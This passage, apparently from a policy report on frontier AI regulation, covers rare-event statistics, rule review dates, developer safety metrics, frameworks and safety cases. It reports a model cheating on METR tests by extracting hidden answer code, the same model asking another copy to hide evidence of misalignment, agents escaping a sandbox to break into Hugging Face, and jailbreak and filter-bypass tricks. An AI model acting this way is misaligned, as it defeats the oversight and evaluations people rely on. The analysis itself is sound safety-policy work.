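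A larger fleet shortens the wait, but the extra evidence comes from cars already carrying passengers. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take over 50 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, calculated that 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would reach 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. An AI developer can likewise learn about a model's failures much faster by releasing it to millions of people, but this exposes those people to the failures.

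### Estimating rare behaviour from limited tests

AI models have one advantage over flight computers and cars, because developers can run many copies cheaply and faster than real time. Developers need to test at this scale because language models answer billions of requests a day, and a harmful answer that appears once in a million requests appears thousands of times a day. If a developer tries 10,000 typical requests and sees no harmful answer, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 under the 3/T rule, or 300,000 harmful answers per billion requests.

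*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, presents a way to extrapolate from small tests. For each prompt, the team estimated the probability, p, that the model would give a harmful answer, rather than just recording whether it gave one. This probability is often above zero even when the model refuses almost every time. The team then took the ten highest probabilities in the test and plotted −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The points lay close to a straight line, which the team extended to predict how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer.

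In one comparison, researchers used 900 prompts that asked for help with dangerous chemicals or biological substances to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 such prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of cases. Across all tests of this kind, including those that started from as few as 100 prompts, 72 percent of forecasts were that accurate. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Accuracy within a factor of ten could warn a developer that a problem is coming, but it is too coarse for a regulator to tell whether a rule has halved the rate of harmful answers.

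The results also depend on several simplifications. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this took much less computation than judging every possible answer. The larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas real use can be millions of times larger. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they see what works.

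In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tackled the related problem of estimating p for a single prompt without asking the model tens of thousands of times. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. For example, if the unsafe version produces a particular harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

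Their experiments show why a developer should not rely on asking each question once. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions when asked once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the questions. Rewording one question, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, also raised another model's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19 percent. Estimates for a handful of prompts are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in public. But when Angell and colleagues had estimates for thousands of prompts, they could predict the worst results on similar prompts they had not tested.

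Their method requires access to the model's weights, so a regulator would need the weights or the developer's cooperation. They tested it on small models and single questions, not on agents carrying out long tasks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour without looking inside the model. Its experiments covered ten open-weight and two frontier models, and focused on behaviour that uses excessive computing resources. The estimates varied substantially between models and between sets of prompts. The paper also notes that OpenAI's simulations of real-world use lose precision when an event is rare enough.

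All three papers estimate how often a model behaves badly under a specified set of prompts. A regulator could use such estimates as safety metrics and see them change within weeks. But like capability test results, they do not measure the chance of a disaster.

### Heavy tails and moving rates

The Poisson calculations count every event equally, but an outcome goal may concern total harm. Harm is heavy-tailed when a few very large events account for much of the total. Suppose, on average, an industry has an accident that kills 10 people once a year, one that kills 100 once a decade, one that kills 1,000 once a century, and one that kills 10,000 once a millennium. Each size contributes an average of 10 deaths a year, so the true average is 40. But about 90 percent of decades contain neither of the two largest kinds. A regulator looking at such a decade would see about 20 deaths a year, half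 the true average, with no sign in the data that anything was missing.

A rule could also look successful in such an industry while leaving most of the danger. If it prevented all of the smallest accidents and none of the others, the number of accidents would fall by about 90 percent, but expected deaths would fall by only a quarter. A regulator can reduce this problem by counting events of different sizes separately, though the largest will still be too rare for their count to show whether the rule works.

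Events may also not be independent. One criminal gang that finds a way around a model's safeguards might carry out five break-ins in a week. If break-ins always came in groups of five, the regulator would need about 100 expected break-ins instead of 20 to detect that the number of groups had halved. At 40 break-ins a year, the wait would grow from six months to two and a half years.

A steady rate is even less plausible for frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model changed about every seven weeks, so even a six-month count would span three or four changes. The risk may not jump each time, since a new leader may be only slightly more capable than the last, but ten years of records would cover many systems and a changing level of risk.

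A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety when the danger is growing. Suppose the rate of disasters doubles every year. The expected number over the whole record is then less than twice the expected number in the latest year, because the earlier years add only a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the latest year's number. At 95 percent confidence, a clean record is consistent with up to about three expected disasters in total, so the upper bound for the latest year cannot fall below about 1.5, however long the record is. Most of the early years are almost irrelevant because the systems that might cause a disaster now did not exist then.

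Changes to a released model raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could be worse than the old one by any amount. An engineer would have to run the repaired program for a long time again to be highly confident that it was at least as reliable as before.

Changes in the underlying rate can also hide a rule's effect. If a rule halves the number of AI-assisted break-ins that would otherwise occur, while better models double it, the count stays the same and the rule looks useless. A useless rule can also look effective if criminals lose interest in AI for unrelated reasons. Ideally, the regulator would compare developers covered by the rule with similar developers that were not. But if the rule covers every large developer in a country, the regulator can only use foreign or smaller firms for comparison, and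 these differ in many other ways. Kalra and Paddock faced a milder version of this problem, because human driving was also improving. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a self-driving car that was as safe as human drivers at the start of a long test might have been less safe than them by the end.

### Deadlines, review dates and triggers

Laws and rules often contain dates, but the dates do different jobs.

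A rule might set a deadline of 1 January for every developer to publish a safety framework. On that day the regulator can find out who has complied, but not whether frameworks make disasters less likely.

On a rule's review date, the regulator judges the rule itself and decides whether to keep, change or abandon it. Regulators sometimes don't set a review date, and government auditors have criticised them for it.

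A trigger starts the same kind of review when a particular event occurs. The event might be a model reaching a new capability level, such as reliably completing the simulated 32-step network attack, or the first serious incident of a certain type. Triggers suit a technology that changes at an unpredictable speed. If a regulator scheduled a review for 2030, the models its rule was written for might be gone by 2028.

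Triggers have weaknesses too, because developers who run the tests have some control over when a trigger goes off, and a badly chosen trigger may never go off. A regulator can guard against this by also setting a deadline, so that it reviews the rule after three years or when a model reaches the new level, whichever comes first. Triggers that depend on incidents also distort the comparison of results before and after a rule change. If a regulator tightens a rule after an unusually bad year, the next year will probably be better even if the change did nothing, because the bad year was partly bad luck.

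Fixing the timeframe in advance matters for statistical as well as political reasons. A regulator that can choose when to look may wait for a good result. If it tests a useless rule on ten separate periods, and each test has a 5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting that the rule works, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one test will do so.

### Deriving a review date

A regulator can work out a sensible date from the number of events it expects to observe. It begins by choosing an event it can count and finding the current rate, r. It then decides on the smallest improvement that would justify the rule, which determines the number of expected events it needs, N. Firms also need time to comply, and reports of the last events take time to arrive. So

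review date = start date + time to comply + N/r + reporting delay

Suppose a rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, firms have six months to comply, and reports arrive within three months. The regulator wants to detect a halving in a type of near miss that occurs 40 times a year, and it knows the old rate well. It needs to count for long enough to expect 20 events at the old rate, which takes six months, so it can review the rule on 1 April 2028. If the near miss occurs only four times a year, counting takes five years and the review moves to October 2032. At the pace Epoch AI found, the leading model would change about 37 times during those five years.

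If use of AI is growing, the regulator should count events per user or per billion requests, and plan to judge the rule once usage is expected to be high enough to produce 20 events at the old rate. It also has to watch for changes in reporting, because a rule that introduces a duty to report near misses may increase the number of reports even as near misses fall. The regulator then needs either a period of counting under the new duty before it can measure improvement, or another data source that the duty does not affect.

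For disasters themselves, the formula gives 200 years or more, so a regulator reviewing the rule in 2030 cannot judge it by the number of disasters. To judge the rule by then, the regulator has to name other evidence in advance, such as precursors, test results or an examination of how well safeguards work.

### Judging early or late

In the example with four near misses a year, a regulator that didn't want to wait until 2032 could count for two years instead. At the old rate, it would expect eight near misses in that time. To keep the chance of wrongly concluding that the rule worked below 5 percent, it would have to see three or fewer. A rule that halved the rate would pass this test only 43 percent of the time, so a regulator that treated every failed test as proof that the rule had failed would often abandon a good rule.

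While a regulator waits for data, a bad rule stays in force and a gap in the rules stays open. This can last for years, as it did in offshore drilling. US regulators began encouraging drilling companies to adopt safety management programmes voluntarily in the mid-1990s. According to the Transportation Research Board report, they proposed in 2006 to make a version compulsory but did not complete the rule until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon exploded. An AI regulator that waits for strong data may also get a precise answer about models that nobody uses any more.

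A regulator can judge a rule earlier by accepting weaker proof. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses a confidence level of 50 percent for vehicle components, instead of 95 percent. At that level, a regulator could claim a disaster rate below 0.01 a year after 69 years without a disaster, instead of 300. This makes little difference for disasters, but it could considerably shorten the time needed to judge a rule by counting precursors. The right standard depends on what the regulator will do with the answer. Asking developers for more data requires less proof than repealing a rule or forcing a company to withdraw a model.

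A regulator can also review a rule more than once. Kalra and Paddock recommend what they call planned adaptive regulation, in which the regulator arranges from the start to gather new knowledge, for instance through pilot studies, reviews it at scheduled intervals, and changes the requirements accordingly. For frontier AI, the regulator could check after a year whether firms had complied, whether the data were usable and whether anything had gone badly wrong. In a later review, it could check whether the precursor rate had fallen, using a stricter statistical test to allow for the extra look at the data.

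The regulator also has to decide beforehand what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be for rare disasters. If a rule must be proven to work in order to continue, almost no rule against rare disasters will survive its first review, but requiring proof of failure before ending a rule would keep almost all of them in place indefinitely. A more workable default would be to extend the rule for a fixed period, provided that the regulator explains what it has learned and what evidence it expects to have by the next review.

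## The safety metrics AI developers choose for themselves

Developers already publish some of the evidence that a regulator could use while it waits for enough events to count. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the tests they ran and the results. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, estimating how much danger its models pose with their safeguards in place. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

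The metrics in these documents and in safety frameworks cover dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards resist misuse, unwanted model behaviour, monitoring coverage, the security of the model's weights, and incidents. The company usually picks the test and the sample, and decides what result is good enough.

### Dangerous capabilities

A capability score measures how well a model performs tasks that could help someone cause serious harm or that would speed up AI development. The score is based on a set of tasks or questions, some much more realistic than others. For example, METR reports that when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran trials in which novices used the model, tested whether the model could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

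Anthropic's August report includes a test of how well its models could substitute for its own researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Someone at Anthropic therefore has to judge how much a model that scores 62.8 percent would speed up progress.

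A test also stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached that point, according to ai.rud.is. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported a similar problem in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

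### Safeguards and behaviour

Tests of safeguards measure how often attackers get through. An attacker might use a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safeguards, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page. The attacks tested come from the company's own testers, outside experts or the public. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic held a one-week bug bounty in which outsiders tried prompt injections on a live system. A week of attempts by whoever takes part may be a poor guide to what a criminal could do in six months.

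A safety result depends on what the company tests. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but Anthropic found that its additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. The company could truthfully report either that the new model was less robust or that the product, with safeguards, was about as robust as before. Developers also choose which refusals to report. In tests involving cyberattacks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. A company that published only the refusal rate for malicious requests could improve its score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

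Anthropic sets some of its pass marks relative to its own earlier work. For example, it promises that its filters against chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as the first version it deployed. Meeting this standard would keep the filters from getting weaker than that version, but would not show that the first version was good enough.

Other tests measure how often the model itself behaves badly, for instance by lying, cheating or sabotaging work. Developers look for this in simulated situations and in records of real use. Anthropic summarises its findings as a verbal rating, which shows the direction of a change but not its size. In August 2026, for example, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

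Less observed misbehaviour does not always mean a safer model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated fairly openly. METR considered this partly reassuring, because if OpenAI's methods caught overt cheating, they would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

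### Monitoring, security and incidents

Monitoring coverage is the share of a model's use that a company checks. It should be measured against all use, including use by staff and contractors. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time. After disclosing it, the company also revised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, ai.rud.is reports.

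A filter that performs very well on a test set still misses any harmful request that never reaches it. If a filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests it checks but runs on only 90 percent of traffic, it stops about 89 percent of all harmful requests, assuming they are spread evenly across traffic. It will stop fewer if attackers find the unfiltered route.

The security of model weights is harder to quantify, because a company cannot sensibly wait for thefts and count them. Developers instead describe their controls, and some arrange outside audits or compare their security with RAND's 1-to-5 scale. Each company decides which level to aim for. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for its more dangerous categories of model, but the company does not promise to reach that level unilaterally. Level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable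 attackers, but RAND considers it impossible at present.

Incident counts are the closest to an outcome because they record things that went wrong outside a test. But they also depend on what the company decides to call an incident and how hard it looks, so a company that monitored less would have fewer to report. OpenAI monitors the use of its models inside the company and told METR about several kinds of incident, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's public account doesn't give the number of incidents or the amount of use that produced them, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

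### How scoring can change a result

Even when everyone agrees on a test, the result can depend heavily on how it is scored. METR's main measure of capability is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates this from the model's success rate on software tasks of different lengths.

GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to evaluate because METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated this model's result in two other ways.

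| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The estimates differ so much because the success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing honestly three times and cheating three times. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the tester discards those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent, so it is shorter than this task if cheating counts as failure and longer under either alternative.

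Each way of scoring has some merit. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, although it might have managed without cheating. Finding a hidden flaw also takes skill, and someone worried about cyberattacks would want a test to measure that skill. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, although it sounds neutral. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

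The choice of how to count cheating also affects comparisons between companies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule, but counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

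### What companies commit to measuring

A company could settle many of these choices in advance in its safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines how far twelve companies' frameworks do so. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted the criteria by importance. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Companies scored lower for writing that they "may" do something than for promising to do it.

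Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would score 54 percent. That figure may be slightly too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each of the 65 criteria also picks up any scores that were too generous. But it suggests that most companies could promise considerably more without inventing anything new.

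The companies did especially badly on stating a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Some describe the harm they want to avoid. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the twelve says what probability of such an event it would accept, so a regulator could not check their decisions against a probability ceiling.

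*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends pairing indicators of danger with indicators of safeguard effectiveness. Stelling and colleagues also looked for these pairs, and for an explanation of why each pair keeps the remaining risk within the company's tolerance.

Most frameworks fall well short of this. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for setting numerical thresholds of danger. OpenAI was a partial exception because its highest threshold for AI self-improvement includes achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No company scored more than 10 percent for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1 percent.

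Google DeepMind scored highest for linking indicators to a risk tolerance, at 50 percent, because it explains why particular capabilities call for particular levels of security. OpenAI and Meta each scored 25 percent, and half of the companies scored 10 percent or less. None of the companies showed in advance that its thresholds would keep risk below a stated level.

The study measures what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A company can score well with a threshold that is far too high, or badly because it does not publish its good practices. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company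 that came third. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check whether the twelve documents state a probability.

### Changing the commitments

A precise commitment is of limited use if a company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. Google DeepMind previously defined one of its thresholds as substantially accelerating AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates" and gave no number. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes, and without one it is hard for outsiders to tell whether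 a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

Anthropic explained the changes when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and the company implied that it would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from a more demanding set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

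The company gave several reasons:

- If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than Anthropic expected, so reaching one did not produce a strong case for action by other companies or governments.
- Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve.

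Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* another justification, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's old policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic was still examining the danger, and had meanwhile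 published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but a model would now have to be much more capable before the policy required a detailed safety argument.

Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to version 3.0 but later took a more positive view. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that the promise to pause had always been weaker than it sounded because a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher, arguing that Anthropic broke promises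 that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own commitments, and that no outside standard prevented this.

Anthropic introduced its risk reports in version 3.0, along with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable". In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had met two of these goals by selecting and starting two ambitious security research projects and by finishing an internal report on data retention. These are output measures and do not show whether its models or its security have improved. Williams and Freund observe that the company sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, while independent review of a risk report is required only in narrow circumstances.

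Readers noticed that the policy's new research threshold could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of AI progress, and Anthropic specified overall progress in version 3.1. By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is also an argument for regulation. If a company cannot keep a strict commitment because its competitors have not made one, a rule covering all of them would remove much of the problem. Anthropic accepts this, and writes in its policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate.

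### Why let companies choose

AI companies know their systems better than outsiders do, partly because they have training records and logs of internal use. They can use these to design tests for weaknesses that outsiders have not heard of. METR notes that an evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

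A regulator that had required the quick biology tests of a few years ago would now be collecting excellent scores that were little help in judging the risk. Anthropic had trouble keeping even its own rules up to date. In 2024 it replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy with ones it considered better, and later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. A regulator would find such amendments harder because it usually has to consult before changing a rule.

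The same flexibility lets a company relax its requirements. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. The company's explanation, that rushing makes the tests worse, is plausible, but outsiders have no independent way to judge whether the extra three months were necessary.

Letting each company choose also makes results hard to compare. In METR's collection of biological and chemical weapons thresholds, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Magic asks whether a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. A model could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's, so a regulator could not rank two companies by how many thresholds their models had crossed.

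Comparisons over time can fail too, when a developer changes its benchmarks. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark whose results cannot be compared with older published ones. Shared benchmarks help, such as the prompt-injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan, on which Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far. But a company that expects to do badly on a voluntary benchmark can decline to take part or to publish its score.

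Companies can also publish only the flattering results from their own tests. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and its developer compares them on 20 tests whose results vary by chance. The new model will score better on about ten. If the developer publishes only those ten, the new model will look safer on every published measure, even though each result is accurate.

Anthropic publishes some unflattering results. It disclosed that Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable, that Sonnet 5 refused too many requests, and that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. These disclosures are evidence that the company does not publish only favorable results, but readers cannot tell how many other tests it ran.

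## Linking a firm's metrics to the outcome goal

A developer can report accurate test results that have little to do with disasters, so the proposal requires the developer to give a causal argument linking its metrics to the outcome goal. The argument explains the steps by which a change in the metric would change the chance of the outcome, and roughly how large that effect would be. It can fail if the metric doesn't track what it is meant to measure, as when a jailbreak test uses only old attacks, or if what it measures matters little to the outcome, as when criminals have an easier route. A correlation between the metric and the outcome is not enough, since a thermometer reading can indicate illness but cooling the thermometer doesn't treat the patient.

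### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that people make 20 serious attempts a year to use a company's model in an attack that could kill thousands. Of these attempts, 5 percent get past the model's safeguards, and 2 percent of those that get past end in disaster. The expected number of disasters is

20 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.02 a year

or one every 50 years on average. If the company halves the bypass rate to 2.5 percent, the figure falls to 0.01.

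But a disaster could also happen if thieves stole the model's weights and ran the model without safeguards. Suppose theft adds 0.015 disasters a year. The better safeguards then reduce the total from 0.035 to 0.025, or by about 29 percent. Even perfect safeguards against misuse could not bring it below 0.015.

The test may also be wrong. If real attackers get through four times as often as the company's testers did, the true bypass rate is 20 percent, and misuse alone causes 0.08 disasters a year.

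| Expected disasters a year | Misuse | Stolen weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test is accurate, before the improvement | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Test is accurate, after the improvement | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| Test understates bypasses fourfold, before | 0.08 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Test understates bypasses fourfold, after | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.055 |

A test that is always wrong by the same factor can still show whether things are improving. In the last two rows, halving the bypass rate cuts the total by 42 percent, which is more than the company would have claimed. But such a test is a poor way to check whether a company has met a ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.03, the company would calculate a total of 0.025 and appear to meet it, while the true total would be 0.055. And if the company had improved its score by blocking only the attacks in the test, the true bypass rate might not have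 fallen at all.

The 2 percent figure is an average, so halving the bypass rate may not halve the risk. Suppose that half of the attempts that get through come from amateurs, who succeed 0.5 percent of the time, and half come from experts, who succeed 3.5 percent of the time. A new filter that stops all the amateurs and none of the experts would halve the bypass rate, but expected disasters from misuse would fall only from 0.02 to 0.0175. To claim that it had halved the risk, the company would need evidence that the filter stops experts as often as amateurs.

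### Event trees

Engineers lay out chains like this in an event tree. The tree starts with an initiating event, such as an attempted misuse, and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of reaching its end. Nuclear engineers have used event trees since the 1970s to estimate the frequency of reactor core damage.

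An event tree could break down the 5 percent bypass rate. Suppose the model answers a quarter of harmful requests and a separate filter misses a fifth of the harmful answers, so that 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of attempts get through. This is correct only if the filter misses a fifth of the answers that attackers actually get from the model. An attacker who disguises a request as computer code may fool both the model and the filter, and a company that tested each safeguard separately would not notice. If the filter misses 60 percent of the answers obtained by such tricks, then 15 percent of attempts get through, and misuse causes 0.06 disasters a year instead of 0.02.

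Coglianese makes a similar point about industrial accidents, where the danger often comes from how components interact rather than the failure of any one of them. A metric for a single component can easily miss that danger.

AI developers rely heavily on combining safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm or raise an alarm. After the company's agents escaped their controls in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from the outside world) alone. It now monitors all internal use of models that have access to tools. To estimate how much protection the monitoring adds, the company would have to test it on models that had already escaped a sandbox, since those may also be better at evading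 a monitor.

An event tree also contains only the routes that somebody thought of. In the worked example, a company that forgot about theft would have put the total at 0.01 after improving its safeguards, less than half the correct figure.

### Paired indicators

A safeguard that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* addresses this by recommending paired indicators of danger and safeguards.

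Suppose the company in the worked example trains a more capable model, and 4 percent of the attempts that get through now end in disaster instead of 2 percent. To keep misuse at 0.02 disasters a year, the company needs a bypass rate of

0.02 / (20 × 0.04) = 0.025

or 2.5 percent. It can commit to this before training the model: if the danger doubles, the bypass rate has to halve. The difficulty lies in getting from a score on a capability test to the 4 percent, and the company would have to defend that step with expert judgment or trials.

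Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed something similar for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each time a model was about to exceed an agreed capability limit, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The danger indicator would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations. The requirements for the first limit would focus on how well the developer can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

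Perplexity has the advantage of not depending on a particular set of tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore improve a model's reasoning and make it much more dangerous without reaching the next limit, unless the other evaluations detected the change. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them.

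### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A safety case states the developer's claim, the system and use it covers, the argument, and the evidence for each step.

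For the worked example, the main claim might be that the improved model causes no more than 0.03 disasters a year. The company could divide this into smaller claims:

- Misuse causes no more than 0.01. The evidence is the company's records of past attempts, its bypass tests, and expert estimates of how often an attacker with the model's help would succeed.
- Stolen weights cause no more than 0.015. The evidence is a security audit and an estimate of what thieves would do with the model.
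- All other routes together cause no more than 0.005.

The claim about other routes would be the hardest to support, because it covers routes nobody has thought of. But a reader can at least see that the main claim depends on it, which would not be obvious from a page of test scores.

Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world is probably infeasible. It instead wants a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Its publications on the subject are sketches, and it expects that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

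Much of that length would cover the steps between the metric and the outcome. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company trains the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The company can measure how well the agent debates. To conclude that the agent is safe, the company also has to show that good debaters are mostly honest, that this agent will stay honest at work, and that its work can tolerate a few errors. A precise debate score would provide little evidence for any of these claims.

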